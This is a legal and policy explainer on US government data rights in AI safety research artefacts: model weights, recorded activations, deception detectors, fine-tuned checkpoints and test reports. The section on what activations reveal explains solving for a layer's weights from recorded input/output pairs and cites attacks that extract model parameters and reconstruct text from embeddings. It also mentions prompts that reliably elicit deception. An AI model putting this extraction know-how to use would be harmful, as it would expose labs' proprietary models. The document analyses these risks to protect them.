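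The government receives unlimited rights in some material even when private money paid for all of it. For safety research, the most important such exception covers studies, analyses, test data and similar data that the performer produces for the contract, if the contract specified the study, analysis or test as part of the work. The exception is in both the department's instructions to contracting officers and clause 252.227-7989.

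If the contract for the deception monitor requires the company to measure how often the monitor misses a deceptive answer, the department gets unlimited rights in the results and may publish them, even if the company paid for the library or a lab paid for the model under test. If the company runs another test on its own initiative, the exception does not apply, and the rights in those results depend on the ordinary funding test. A lab joining such a project should therefore read the description of the work as closely as the data rights clause.

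The government also gets unlimited rights in the following:

- Data that describes what an item does and how it fits with other items, in enough detail for someone to find a substitute. The rules call this "form, fit, and function data".
- Data that people need to install, operate or maintain an item, or to train others on it, apart from detailed manufacturing or process data.
- Software documentation that the contract requires the performer to deliver.
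- Corrections and changes to data or software that the government supplied.
- Material that is already public, or that the performer has released without restrictions.
- Material in which the government already has unlimited rights, or on which earlier restrictions have expired.

For privately developed software, the deviation mistakenly refers to exceptions 12 to 15 in a list that ends at 11, so the department's instructions don't make clear which exceptions apply. The contract clause, however, expressly gives the government unlimited rights in publicly available software, so a company that publishes its library could not then deliver the same code under restricted rights.

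### Commercial software

None of the four standard licences applies automatically to commercial software. The Defense Department should normally accept the licence that the company customarily offers to the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet the users' needs. If the department wants additional rights, it must negotiate for them and list them in the contract. It cannot require the company to give up rights, or to hand over technical information that ordinary customers do not receive, except information about modifications that the government paid for.

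Software developed or regularly used for non-government purposes is commercial if the company has sold, leased or licensed it to the public, has offered to, or will make it available to the public in time to meet the contract's delivery date. A minor modification for the government does not change this status if it is of a kind that commercial customers ordinarily get or does not significantly alter the software's non-government function.

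This definition does not depend on who paid for development. A company that uses some contract money to improve its commercial product could therefore argue that the customary licence still covers the whole product. The department would probably reply that substantial changes for a military purpose are not minor. A company that plans to make this argument should get the contracting officer's written agreement before starting work.

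The commercial rule suits a frontier lab that sells access to its models better than restricted rights do, because the lab writes the licence. Whether the rule covers the model weights depends partly on whether weights count as software.

A different rule covers technical data about commercial products. The government may use such data internally, but it may not use the data to make more copies of the product and generally may not release the data to outsiders without permission. The main exceptions resemble those for non-commercial data and include form, fit and function data and data needed for operation or maintenance, but not studies and test data. However, if the government paid for part of the product's development, clause 252.227-7989 applies to technical data about that part and restores the exception for studies and test data.

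### Specially negotiated licences

The two sides can agree on different terms when the standard licences do not suit them. The department might accept less than unlimited rights in the classification module in return for a lower price, or pay for permission to run the recording library on 50 machines. The department does not have to accept less than the standard rights, and a contracting officer may not demand more as a condition of the award.

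The government may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or less than restricted rights in non-commercial software. A lab that delivers non-commercial software under a standard defence contract therefore could not negotiate a term barring the department from showing it to support contractors. It could instead try to keep the software off the list of deliverables, or provide it as a commercial product under its own licence.

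Any special licence must be part of the contract and state who outside the government may receive the material. The Department of War tells contracting officers that they should generally seek additional rights only when they need to disclose the material outside the government, or when competition between suppliers should save more than the rights cost. For technical data under limited rights, contracting officers should first consider alternatives, such as buying an equivalent item that meets a performance specification.

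Research contracts can also include a term about publishing for sale. If the performer publishes the listed work for sale within 24 months of the delivery date in the contract, the government agrees not to publish it for sale while the work remains reasonably available for purchase. The government can still use its other rights.

### Small-business research awards

The funding test works differently in two programmes for small companies, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). The government may pay for all of the development and still receive only limited rights in the technical data and restricted rights in the software. This protection lasts 20 years from the award. The government then gets government purpose rights, which here are permanent and do not become unlimited rights.

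In the worked example, the government had unlimited rights in the $600,000 classification module from the start. If a small company had built the same module under an SBIR contract awarded on 1 March 2027, the government would have restricted rights until 1 March 2047. After that, it could share the module for government purposes, but could not let a rival sell it commercially.

Even under the small-business clause, the government gets unlimited rights in user manuals, data needed for operation and maintenance, and material that is already public. But the clause has no exception for studies and test data. A small company that tests an AI model under a contract with this clause can therefore usually protect the results, whereas a company with an ordinary defence contract could not.

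The protection also covers later contracts that extend or complete the original research, even if the money comes from outside the small-business programmes. Delivering the same software again does not restart the 20-year period, but new portions get their own, so a company should record which contract produced each version of its code. The department may ask for a broader licence only after the award, and may not make the award conditional on the company granting one.

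University researchers are most likely to encounter these rules through a spin-out company. Under STTR, a small company works with a research institution, and the two must sign an agreement that allocates ownership of inventions, data and software, and submit it with the proposal. If the agreement conflicts with the government's terms and they cannot resolve the conflict, the proposal is ineligible for an award.

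### Listing and marking restricted material

Before the award, a performer must give the contracting officer a signed list of the technical data and non-commercial software that it intends to deliver with restrictions. For each item, the list states the reason for the restriction, the licence that the performer thinks should apply, and the person or company claiming the restriction. The list must include restrictions claimed by subcontractors and suppliers.

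For the deception monitor, the company would list the recording library under restricted rights because it developed the library entirely at private expense. It would list the alert system under government purpose rights because of the mixed funding. It would not list the classification module, because the government will have unlimited rights in it.

If the company omits the list, the contracting officer should give it a chance to correct the mistake. If it still does not provide the list, it is ineligible for the award. It can add items later only if it has new information or left them out by accident, and accidental omissions do not qualify if they would have materially affected the choice of winner. The department may consider the effect of the restrictions when it compares proposals, but may not prohibit a company from offering restricted material.

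The list is attached to the contract, and the performer may deliver an item with a restrictive marking only if the item is on the list, although being listed does not prove that the restriction is valid.

The performer must then mark each restricted deliverable with one of the standard legends in the contract clause. Each legend identifies the contractor, the contract and the government's licence, and the legend for government purpose material must also include an expiry date. "Confidential" and "proprietary" are not approved markings. If a performer uses the wrong wording, the contracting officer can give it 60 days to correct the marking, and can remove or ignore the marking if it is not corrected.

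Forgetting the marking is more dangerous, because the department may presume that it has unlimited rights in unmarked material and release it. The performer normally has six months to ask for permission to add a marking. It must show that the omission was accidental and that the restriction is justified, and accept that the government is not liable for any earlier disclosure. The contracting officer should refuse if the department has already sent the material outside the government without restrictions. By then, a correction would probably be too late to protect a trade secret.

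The new restricted-rights legend mistakenly cites the old software clause, 252.227-7014, which the deviation has removed. A performer that corrects the number risks using an unapproved legend, but copying the error may create confusion. The safest course would be to ask the contracting officer in writing which version to use.

### Challenges to a restriction

The department may challenge a restriction if it has reasonable grounds to think the restriction is invalid, but not merely because it wants broader rights. A contracting officer often begins by asking for an explanation and supporting records, but does not have to. The formal challenge is a written notice that gives the company 60 days to justify its claim, or longer if the company shows that it needs more time.

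The performer must keep records that support each restriction. For the recording library, the best evidence would be accounts showing who paid the engineers, and dated code and test results from before the contract. If the performer does not respond to a challenge, the contracting officer will decide that the restriction is unjustified.

The company can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The government must respect the restriction for 90 days after the decision, and until the case ends if the company appeals in time. A company that chooses the court can give notice within the 90 days and then has one year from the decision to sue. The head of an agency can allow disclosure sooner in urgent or compelling circumstances, but only to recipients bound by nondisclosure terms. The company can still claim damages if it wins.

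The government usually has six years to issue a challenge, from final payment or delivery of the material, whichever is later. It has no time limit if the material is public or the claim is fraudulent. For technical data about commercial products, contracting officers must presume that the company paid for the development, so the department has to produce evidence that the company did not.

Subcontractors can claim their own restrictions and deal directly with the government in a dispute. They can also deliver restricted material to the government without showing it to the main contractor. A frontier lab subcontracting to a university could keep its material from the university this way. The university is not allowed to use the award of a subcontract as leverage to obtain rights in the lab's software or data.

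### Delivery and deferred ordering

The government can use these licences only for material it receives, and the data rights clauses do not require the performer to deliver anything, as the Department of Defense pointed out in 2014. The contract must separately list each item, usually in a contract data requirements list, which describes what the performer must deliver, when, and in what form.

Many contracting officers mistakenly believed that the rights clauses also required delivery, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*. In November 2025 the department updated its manual on contractor data, partly to correct this belief. The law firm expects future contracts to specify deliverables more clearly and the department to seek broader rights.

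Under the deviation, the department should acquire only the data, software and rights it needs. But under its guidance, buyers should consider every element they may need over the life of a software system, including source code, build scripts, libraries, test results and data sets. A performer should expect a long first draft of the deliverables list and question any item the department has no clear use for.

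The guidance also describes alternatives to delivery for privately developed software. The department can agree to use the software on the company's own systems, or the parties can place a copy with an independent escrow agent, which releases it only if a specified event occurs. A frontier lab would probably prefer either arrangement to handing over a copy of its model. The contract should state what government staff may download or copy, because an access agreement can permit both.

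The performer must obtain a suitable licence for the government or the contracting officer's written approval before including third-party code in a deliverable. The department may withhold up to 10% of the contract price if required technical data is late or faulty, and data with an unlisted restrictive marking counts as faulty.

The 2026 changes kept deferred ordering as clause 252.227-7995. If a contract includes this clause, the department may later order any technical data or software generated under the contract or its subcontracts, even if it was not listed as a deliverable. The department may do so during the work and for three years after it accepts the contract's other deliverables or the contract ends, whichever is later. It pays the performer only for converting, copying and delivering the material.

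"Generated" means first created in the performance of the contract. If the deliverables list for the deception monitor included only a test report, the department could still use this clause to order the classification module and the alert system, and the funding test would determine its rights in each. It could not use the clause to order the recording library, because the company created it before the contract.

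The old deferred delivery clause, 252.227-7026, let the department postpone delivery of items the contract had already identified. The deviation removes that clause, but under the guidance the parties can still negotiate a similar arrangement. Contracting officers should include the deferred ordering clause when the department might need material but has not established a firm requirement before award. A performer that wants to limit later orders should therefore check for this clause as well as the deliverables list, and keep its earlier work separate from anything it creates during the project.

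## How weights, activations and test results fit the categories

The Defense Department's data rights categories predate large AI models. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) describes a framework designed for hardware specifications and early software. The February 2026 rewrite changed the clause numbers but kept the main definitions, none of which mentions AI models or weights. No court appears to have ruled on how these definitions apply to weights, so any classification is an inference.

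Suppose that in the example project, the Defense Department hires the university under a procurement contract containing clause 252.227-7989, and the lab lets the team use its model without charge.

### Whether weights are software

The Department of War defines a computer program as "instructions, rules, or routines" in a form that can make a computer perform a specific operation. Weights partly fit this definition because they determine what the model does with each input, but a file of weights does nothing until separate code loads it and carries out the calculations. This doesn't rule weights out, because the rules expressly count source code as software, and source code also needs other software before a computer can run it.

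A better argument relies on the rest of the software definition, which includes algorithms, formulae and "related material" that would let someone recreate the software. A language model is in effect a very long formula, and the weights are its constants. Someone who has the lab's code but not its weights cannot recreate the model. Evans and Conroy also analyse machine learning under the software rules, and treat updated parameters (another name for weights) as a modification of the code.

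The argument for calling weights a computer database relies more on the literal definition. The clause defines a database as a collection of data in a form that a computer can process, and a weights file is a collection of numbers that the lab's code reads. But almost any program file would meet that test. The rules deal with the overlap by excluding software from databases and databases from software, which is circular. Ordinary usage is more helpful, because people look up individual entries in a database but would learn nothing from looking up a single weight.

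The clause grants rights only in technical data, software and software documentation, and has no separate licence for databases. A database that contains scientific or technical information is technical data. Evans and Conroy suggest that the department may have no rights in other databases, such as one that records claims and how an agency resolved them. A lab could make the same argument about its weights, but it would struggle to show that the product of so much engineering is not technical information.

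Weights are better read as software, mainly because they determine how the model runs and nobody can recreate the model without them. If they are not software, they are almost certainly technical data.

### What depends on the answer

The table assumes that a lab delivers the weights of a model that it developed entirely with its own money.

| Issue | If weights are software | If weights are technical data |
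|---|---|---|
| Standard licence for a non-commercial model | Restricted rights | Limited rights |
| Use inside the government | One computer at a time | No limit on the number of computers |
| Release to foreign governments | The licence has no exception for this | Possible for evaluation or information |
| Exception for data needed to operate an item | Does not apply | Might give the government unlimited rights |
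| Licence for a commercial model | The lab's customary licence | Mostly internal government use, under clause 252.227-7990 |

The exception for operating data is the greatest danger to a lab because it applies even when private money paid for the item. Nobody can operate a model without its weights, so if weights are technical data, the department could claim the right to publish a model it did not fund.

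Evans and Conroy warn that the department has historically read this exception extremely broadly. They think it could try to use the exception to override commercial licences for some datasets, though not for software. In *FlightSafety International v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025), a case about drawings for flight simulators, the Federal Circuit confirmed that private funding does not let a company restrict data of this kind.

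A lab would reply that the exception covers manuals and similar information about a product, while the weights are the product itself. That is probably right, but the argument is untested, so a lab should not rely on it to protect its most valuable asset.

If weights are software, the standard licence, restricted rights, may be too narrow for the department to make practical use of a large model. Large models usually run across many chips and serve many users at once, so the department would have to negotiate a broader licence.

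The government and the lab can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in the contract to treat weights as software. Before the award, the lab should also include the weights in its list of restricted material, claiming restricted rights in them, or limited rights if they turn out to be technical data. The agreed label might not bind a court, but it would be useful evidence of what the parties intended.

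### Newer wording from civilian purchasing

The most recent federal contract language on weights comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts. GSA spent much of 2026 drafting a clause for agencies that buy AI services. The clause would not normally appear in a defence research contract, but it shows how officials might divide a model into parts.

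The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had a category called "Custom Development". According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, the category included changes to a model from training or fine-tuning, but excluded IP the contractor had developed beforehand or independently. The government would have owned these changes, and the contractor could have used them only to perform the contract unless an official approved other uses. If an agency had paid a lab to make its model more honest, the lab would have needed permission to put the improvement into its own products.

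GSA (2026) published a revised draft for comment on 17 June. The government would still have owned custom developments, but the contractor would have kept the base model in its original form, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The draft also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, a provision that Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as an apparent response to industry concerns. Under these terms, the government could have owned a change to a model's weights without any right to see it.

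GSA issued the final clause as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a new definition of a "Fully Open Model", which lists model parameters separately from code and datasets. The definition reasonably describes how engineers work, but it doesn't help a defence contracting officer, who still has to choose between software and technical data. A company bound by the final clause should check its ownership terms and not rely on the drafts.

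Congress has paid more attention to datasets than to weights. Evans and Conroy describe a Senate draft of the fiscal year 2025 defence bill that would have required budgets to include the cost of data for continually training government AI. It would also have barred contractors from using Defense Department data to develop AI independently. Neither proposal would have assigned weights to a data-rights category.

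### When a model is commercial software

If weights are software and that software is commercial, the lab can usually rely on its own licence. The main test for commercial software is whether the lab has sold or licensed it to the public, or offered to. Weights that anyone can download under a public licence clearly qualify.

Most frontier models are harder to classify because the labs sell access to them as a service without releasing the weights. A lab can argue that its customers pay for the software and accept terms that permit them to use it. The definition doesn't require that anyone receive a copy. It would also be strange to exclude some of the most widely used software in the world.

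The department could reply that the customers have bought a service. Someone who queries a model on a lab's computers never copies the weights and so needs no licence to them. Evans and Conroy point out that the civilian rules can count software offered as a service if it meets a similar market test. The defence definition has no such wording, and a court might treat the omission as deliberate.

The lab has the better argument when the department only wants to use the model remotely, like any other customer. Its argument is weaker if it delivers a copy of the weights, which it has never supplied to the public. Even if the model is commercial, the customary licence gives the department no right to a copy of the weights, so the two sides would have to negotiate a special licence for them.

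An internal model that the lab never intends to sell probably falls outside the definition. Labs keep some of their strongest models for their own use, and safety researchers often want other versions that customers cannot buy, such as a model without its safety training. These models may have non-government uses, but the lab has not offered them to the public.

The lab could still claim commercial status if it will put the model on sale by the contract's delivery date, or if the internal version is only a minor modification of a commercial model. Labs commonly fine-tune models for customers, so ordinary fine-tuning might count as a customary type of modification. Training a model to deceive its users would be harder to describe that way, although the lab could argue that the model's main function has not changed significantly.

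Rather perversely, a lab can write its own licence for a model it sells to the public, but must give the government at least restricted rights in an unreleased model it delivers.

### The artefacts in the example project

The table shows the likely position if the government receives each item. The entry for the tool code follows closely from the clause. The entries for the weights, the activations and the fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model after further training) are inferences, because they depend on how a court would classify those items.

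| Artefact | Who paid | Likely category | Likely government rights | What a recipient could learn about the lab's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The lab | Software | The lab's licence if commercial, otherwise restricted rights | Almost everything, since the recipient could run and alter the model |
| Recorded activations | The government, perhaps with free computing from the lab | Technical data | Unlimited rights if the contract specified the recording, otherwise uncertain | The size of its layers, the prompts and possibly some of its weights |
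| Interpretability model trained on the activations | The government, perhaps with free computing from the lab | Software | Unlimited rights, or government purpose rights if the lab paid part of the cost | The size of a layer and how the model represents deception |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | The lab for the base, the government for the change | Software | Uncertain: separate licences for the base and the change, or government purpose rights in the whole | Almost everything |
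| Tool code | The government | Software | Unlimited rights | Little, unless the code contains details of the model's design |
| Test report | The government | Technical data | Usually unlimited rights | Its weaknesses, and perhaps the prompts that expose them |

The tool code is the easiest item to share safely, but code that records activations often contains the names and sizes of the model's layers. The university should put these details in a separate configuration file and leave that file out of the delivery. If the lab's engineers contribute code they wrote at the lab's expense, the team should also keep that code separate so that the lab can claim restricted rights in it.

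### Rights in activations

Activations contain no instructions for a computer, so they are probably a database of technical data. Since they describe the lab's privately funded model, the lab could argue for limited rights. The department could answer that they are part of the detector's development, which it funded.

If the contract specifically requires the university to record the activations, the department has a stronger argument, because the exception for contracted studies and tests extends to "similar data". The lab's best reply would be that its model is a commercial product and that clause 252.227-7990 has no such exception. Nobody knows which argument would win, so the contract should specify the government's rights in the activations.

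GSA's final clause may be more favourable to a lab. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause's definition of "Data Outputs" excludes "technical system-level generated information". That phrase seems to describe activations well, although GSA probably had ordinary system records in mind.

The department could still ask for the activations later under the deferred ordering clause, even if they are not on the list of deliverables. Evans and Conroy also warn that a dataset can reach the government in unexpected ways, such as through a contract term that gives officials unrestricted rights to audit quality or vulnerabilities. A lab could ask for a contract without either term, and for a date by which the university must delete the raw activations.

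### What activations and detectors reveal

The length of each recorded list of activations reveals the width of the model layer it came from. A lab may regard that width as a trade secret. Recordings that include both a layer's inputs and its outputs could reveal much more.

Suppose that one step in the model multiplies a list of 8,000 numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce a new list, *y*:

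*y* = *Wx*

The grid contains 8,000 × 8,000 = 64 million weights. Each recorded pair of *x* and *y* provides 8,000 equations, so 8,000 sufficiently varied pairs provide 64 million equations. The recipient can then solve for every weight, apart from small rounding errors. The model produces one pair for each word or part of a word it reads, so a few long documents could be enough.

Researchers usually record activations at points with more complicated operations between them, so the recipient would have to train an imitation of those operations, which is harder and less exact. Recording only one layer also makes the problem much harder, and one layer may be enough for a simple detector.

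Outsiders can learn some of a model's design without its activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface, for less than $20. A lab that sells access to its model therefore can't assume all of its design is secret. But a large store of internal activations would reveal far more than the model's ordinary answers do.

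Activations can also reveal the prompts. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings, which resemble activations. If the university tests the model on confidential material, it should protect the activations as carefully as the material.

The detector trained on the activations reveals less. A simple one might contain 8,001 learned numbers, one for each of the layer's 8,000 activations and one for the threshold at which it raises a warning. A recipient could learn from these numbers how wide the layer is and which pattern of activations indicates deception, but couldn't do much with the detector without the lab's model. Larger interpretability models can identify thousands or millions of patterns, so they could give a competitor a partial catalogue of the concepts the lab's model represents.

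The government would normally have unlimited rights in a detector it paid for. But if the lab spends $30,000 of its own money on computing to produce the activations, it could argue that the detector had mixed funding. If that argument succeeded, the government would have only government purpose rights for the first five years. The much larger cost of training the base model should not count, because that money paid for different software. A lab that wants to make this argument should record the value of its contribution, and the university should find out whether the lab plans to make it before promising anyone unlimited rights.

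### When the government pays for fine-tuning

The hardest case is a lab that fine-tunes its own model with government money. Suppose a lab has spent $500 million on a non-commercial base model, and the Defense Department pays it $200,000 to train a copy of the model to keep a secret. The government has paid about 0.04% of the total cost.

Evans and Conroy think the government-funded part of a model may be extremely difficult to trace. The company generally has to prove that private money paid for the software. Training a neural network on new data may change only a small part of it, but the company may have no records to prove this. If the model is a black box, identifying separate components may be impossible.

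The arithmetic is easier than this suggests. If the lab keeps a copy of the base weights, it can subtract them from the fine-tuned weights and get an exact record of the change:

change = fine-tuned weights − base weights

The legal question is whether this change is a separable portion of the software, as a sub-routine would be. The change does nothing by itself. After ordinary fine-tuning, almost every weight in the new model is the sum of a privately funded number and a small government-funded adjustment. The lab could argue that it has separated the two exactly, and the department could reply that they are separate only on paper because the model needs both to work.

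If the lab wins that argument, the government gets restricted rights in the base and unlimited rights in the change. If it loses, the checkpoint is a single program with mixed funding, and the government gets government purpose rights in all of it, which become unlimited rights after five years. The government could eventually publish a model that cost $500 million after paying $200,000 toward it.

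The department might go further and claim that the checkpoint is a new program that it funded entirely, which would give it unlimited rights immediately. This argument is weaker because private money paid for most of what makes the checkpoint work. Evans and Conroy likewise expect the government to get government purpose rights when a company modifies an existing sub-routine under a contract, and unlimited rights when the company creates a new one.

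The lab can strengthen its position by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the base weights unchanged. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, the lab might train two narrow grids with 16 × (8,000 + 8,000) = 256,000 weights between them, which is 0.4% of the original 64 million. The lab can store the adapter in its own file and switch it on or off, which makes it much more like a separate sub-routine. Merging the adapter into the base weights before delivery would remove that separation.

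The method also determines what the government receives. If the lab delivers the full checkpoint, the recipient gets practically the whole base model, could use most of its abilities, and might remove the secret with further training. If the lab delivers only the change, the recipient learns the sizes of the layers and something about what the training altered, but cannot run the model. The lab should never deliver both the checkpoint and a full record of the change, because the recipient could subtract the change from the checkpoint and recover the exact base weights.

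A simpler solution is for the lab to pay the $200,000 itself. The whole checkpoint would then be privately funded, and the government's money could pay for the tests. The lab could also keep the checkpoint on its own computers and let the researchers use it there. If the base model is commercial, the lab could argue that its usual licence still covers the fine-tuned version.

The lab should settle the rights to a government-funded checkpoint before developing later products from it. The department might claim that its licence covers the funded portion of each later model. Evans and Conroy add that contractors must identify code in which the government already has rights and avoid charging for those rights again. A lab that cannot trace the funded portion could be accused of making a false claim.

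The civilian rules may be harsher because, according to Evans and Conroy, they don't expressly tell officials to assess funding at the lowest separable level. An agency could therefore argue that even a slight update to a model's parameters under the contract gives it unlimited rights in the delivered software. Evans and Conroy suggest that companies provide a fixed version of the model, or state that any updates will take place outside the contract.

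### Why a test report can carry broader rights than the model

The lab's private spending restricts the government's rights in the model, but usually not its rights in the results of a test that the contract requires. The department could therefore publish the university's report on how well the detector works, even if it had no right to see the model's weights.

This is reasonable from the department's point of view, because it paid for the test to find out whether a system is safe and may need to tell other agencies, contractors or the public. But a report might include sensitive details, such as prompts that reliably make the model deceive its users and the layer that contains the clearest warning signal. The exception covers "test data" as well as studies, so it could apply to the full record of prompts and answers in addition to the summary.

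The lab has a better argument if the report evaluates only its commercial model, not the university's detector. Clause 252.227-7990 might then govern the report, and the government would generally need the lab's permission to release it. Even so, the lab probably could not keep the main scores secret, because the government can freely share form, fit and function data, which includes a product's overall performance characteristics.

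The lab should therefore negotiate the contents of the report before the work begins. The contract could require only overall error rates and a general description of each weakness, while the lab keeps the exact prompts and layer details on its own systems. The department might also agree to a narrower licence, for instance by promising to withhold the most dangerous prompts for 90 days so that the lab has time to fix the model before anyone else sees them.

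## Terms in grants and other transactions

The Defense Department's data rights clauses apply only to its procurement contracts. If the university in the example project had a grant, a civilian agency contract or an other transaction agreement, the government could have quite different rights in the same detector.

### Grants and cooperative agreements

Grants and cooperative agreements carry the same licence, set out in section 200.315 of the general grant rules (eCFR, *Intangible property*, as of August 2026). The university owns the copyright in any work it develops with the money. The agency receives a free, nonexclusive, irrevocable licence to copy, publish and use the work for federal purposes and to let others do the same. The regulation behind this "federal-purpose licence" dates from 1976, according to Harbeson's *Open Access and U.S. Federal Information Policy*.

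The licence resembles government purpose rights, but it does not become unlimited after five years or depend on who paid for the work. A lab that covers half the cost of a grant project therefore does not narrow the government's rights in the resulting code.

The agency may also require the university to put funded works in a public repository. Agencies mainly use this power for papers, but the wording covers any copyrighted work, including software.

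The rule on data should worry a lab more. The government may obtain, reproduce, publish or otherwise use any data produced under the award, for any purpose, but may authorise others to use the data only for "Federal purposes". Activations that the university records with grant money are probably data produced under the award, so the agency could ask for them and publish them, even if it had not listed them as a deliverable. Section 200.315 has no equivalent of limited rights.

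The section mentions trade secrets only in its rule on freedom of information requests. If an agency relies on published findings to develop a regulation, a member of the public can request the research data behind them, but the university may leave out trade secrets and commercial information. That exception does not restrict what the agency itself may obtain. The lab's best protection is its own agreement with the university, which can limit what the team records and what leaves the lab's computers.

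NSF's standard grant conditions let the university own the copyright in software and databases as well as papers. The government's licence covers everything a copyright owner may do, except selling copies to the public. NSF expects researchers to share their primary data with other researchers within a reasonable time, and it encourages them to share software. Applicants explain in a data management plan how they will do this. A team that works on a proprietary model should describe the lab's restrictions in that plan, because NSF could reasonably object if it first heard about them after the award.

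Defense Department grants also follow the grant rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms and Conditions for PROP Article VI* requires them to reserve a licence for "Federal Government purposes". A university with a defence grant therefore does not have to apply the funding test or marking rules in clause 252.227-7989.

### Civilian contracts

Civilian agencies normally use clause 52.227-14 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation in research contracts. The codified version, dated May 2014, gives the government unlimited rights in all data, including software, first produced under the contract. These rights apply even if a company pays part of the cost, because the clause has no equivalent of the government purpose rights category in defence contracts.

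*52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* defines software as programs that "allow or cause" a computer to perform an operation. Weights fit this definition a little better than they fit the defence one, since they allow a model to run but do not run by themselves. But whether weights count as software or technical data matters less in a civilian contract, because the government gets unlimited rights in both when they are new.

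Under the clause, a contractor may claim copyright in an article for a scientific journal or conference without permission. It needs the contracting officer's written permission for almost everything else it first produces under the contract, including software. The main exception is for basic or applied research that only universities and colleges perform. An alternate version of the clause lets them claim copyright in software from that research without permission.

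Without permission to claim copyright in its code, a company has little basis for enforcing an open-source licence. Once the company claims copyright, the government also loses the right to distribute copies of the software to the public, though it may still copy and adapt the software and have others do so on its behalf. A company should therefore ask for permission before it starts work, while it still has some bargaining power.

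The basic clause protects a company's privately developed material more than the defence rules do. The company may withhold qualifying trade secrets and software, and deliver only form, fit and function data. A lab could withhold its weights this way even if the contract called for data about the model. But an agency can add alternate paragraphs that require delivery under restrictions, so the lab should check for them before relying on the right to withhold.

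Two versions of this part of the regulation are in use because of the overhaul of federal purchasing rules in 2025 and 2026. The codified regulation still contained the 2014 clause in March 2026, but agencies adopt the new text through their own deviations, such as the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 27 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026). A team should check the copyright paragraph in its own contract rather than assume that the 2014 wording applies.

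The new FAR Part 27 drops the old section on research that the government and a company sponsored together. That section let contracting officers accept less than unlimited rights when the company made a substantial contribution that could not easily be separated from the government's. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 27 Cross Walk*, a comparison of the old and new texts, marks the section as "Reserved", meaning it is now empty. A lab can still ask for narrower rights in return for its money, but it can no longer cite a rule that expressly allows them.

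### Why the standard rules do not apply to other transactions

The Bayh-Dole Act covers "funding agreements", which it defines as contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. 10 U.S.C. 4021 (*Research projects*) authorises defence research transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants", so these transactions fall outside the Act. The defence data clauses do not apply either, because they belong to the rules for procurement contracts. Kelly (2019), in *IP Rights Under NASA and DoD*, describes these transactions as very attractive to technology companies.

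Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research. Section 4022 covers prototypes directly relevant to the military, and it was the basis for the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier labs. A study of how deception appears in a model's activations would fit under Section 4021, while a working monitor for military operators would fit under Section 4022. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition, so the government has a reason to secure broad rights early.

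Agencies replace the missing rules with their own terms. NSTXL's *How are IP and data rights handled under the OTA*, a page by an organisation that manages such agreements, explains that the parties negotiate IP for each project and that vendors keep the proprietary material they developed beforehand. NSTXL has an interest in attracting vendors, and the government can still get a broad licence to material that a vendor owns. DARPA requires anyone who proposes an other transaction to list every restriction on the government's use of their IP. The list must cover commercial products and subcontractors' material.

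### DARPA's model research agreement

DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research* is a template for agreements under section 4021. The final terms can vary, but the template shows which terms the agency asks for when no statute prescribes them.

The performer keeps title to its inventions, and the patent terms reproduce most of the Bayh-Dole Act, including the preference for US manufacturing and march-in rights on nearly the same four grounds. The main differences are in the deadlines. After an inventor reports an invention internally, the performer has four months to report it to DARPA, instead of two. It then has eight months to say if it does not want title, instead of two years to choose whether to keep it. If the performer misses a deadline, DARPA has 60 days after learning about it to demand title. The ordinary rules no longer contain that limit, so the template protects performers slightly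 more.

The data terms differ much more from those of an ordinary defence contract. The government gets government purpose rights in all data developed or generated under the agreement, whoever paid for it, and these rights do not expand after five years. However, DARPA may order delivery of that data after the project ends and receive unlimited rights in it. The template says DARPA may do this "within 3 after completion", which presumably means three years. A performer should ask DARPA to correct this before signing.

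The table applies these terms to the deception monitor from the earlier example, whose three parts had different sources of funding. The last column uses the template's cost-sharing version.

| Component | Defence contract | DARPA template | DARPA template with cost sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording library, built earlier with private money | Restricted rights | Government purpose rights if it is a listed deliverable | The same |
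| Classification module, paid for by the government | Unlimited rights | Government purpose rights, or unlimited rights if DARPA orders it later | Government purpose rights |
| Alert system, paid for by both | Government purpose rights until March 2032, then unlimited rights | Government purpose rights, or unlimited rights if DARPA orders it later | Government purpose rights |

The company does better with its new software but may do worse with its old software, because the template grants government purpose rights in everything the performer delivers under the agreement's reporting requirements, with no exception for background IP. The template defines limited rights, but its data article never applies them. A company that delivers its recording library should list it in the template's optional attachment for IP restrictions and add a sentence to the data article saying that the attachment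 takes priority.

A lab should also change the march-in terms. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, march-in rights cover only the patented invention. Under the template, if DARPA exercises those rights, the performer must also deliver all data "necessary to achieve practical application" within 60 days, free of charge and with unlimited rights. The definition of data includes software and trade secrets, and the provision also covers data created outside the project. If a patented detection method worked only on one lab's model, DARPA could argue that the model's weights were necessary. The lab could reasonably reply that the method is useful to anyone with access to the model, but it should still exclude the weights by name.

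The remedies for a leak are weak. The template limits claims against DARPA to direct damages, up to the amount the agency has paid so far, and rules out compensation for lost profits. A lab that had received $2 million could recover at most $2 million under the agreement if DARPA mishandled weights that cost $500 million to train. If senior officials from both sides can't settle a dispute, DARPA's deputy director or a delegate makes a final decision, to the extent the law permits. A lab with weights this valuable would be wiser to withhold them than to rely on the agreement for compensation.

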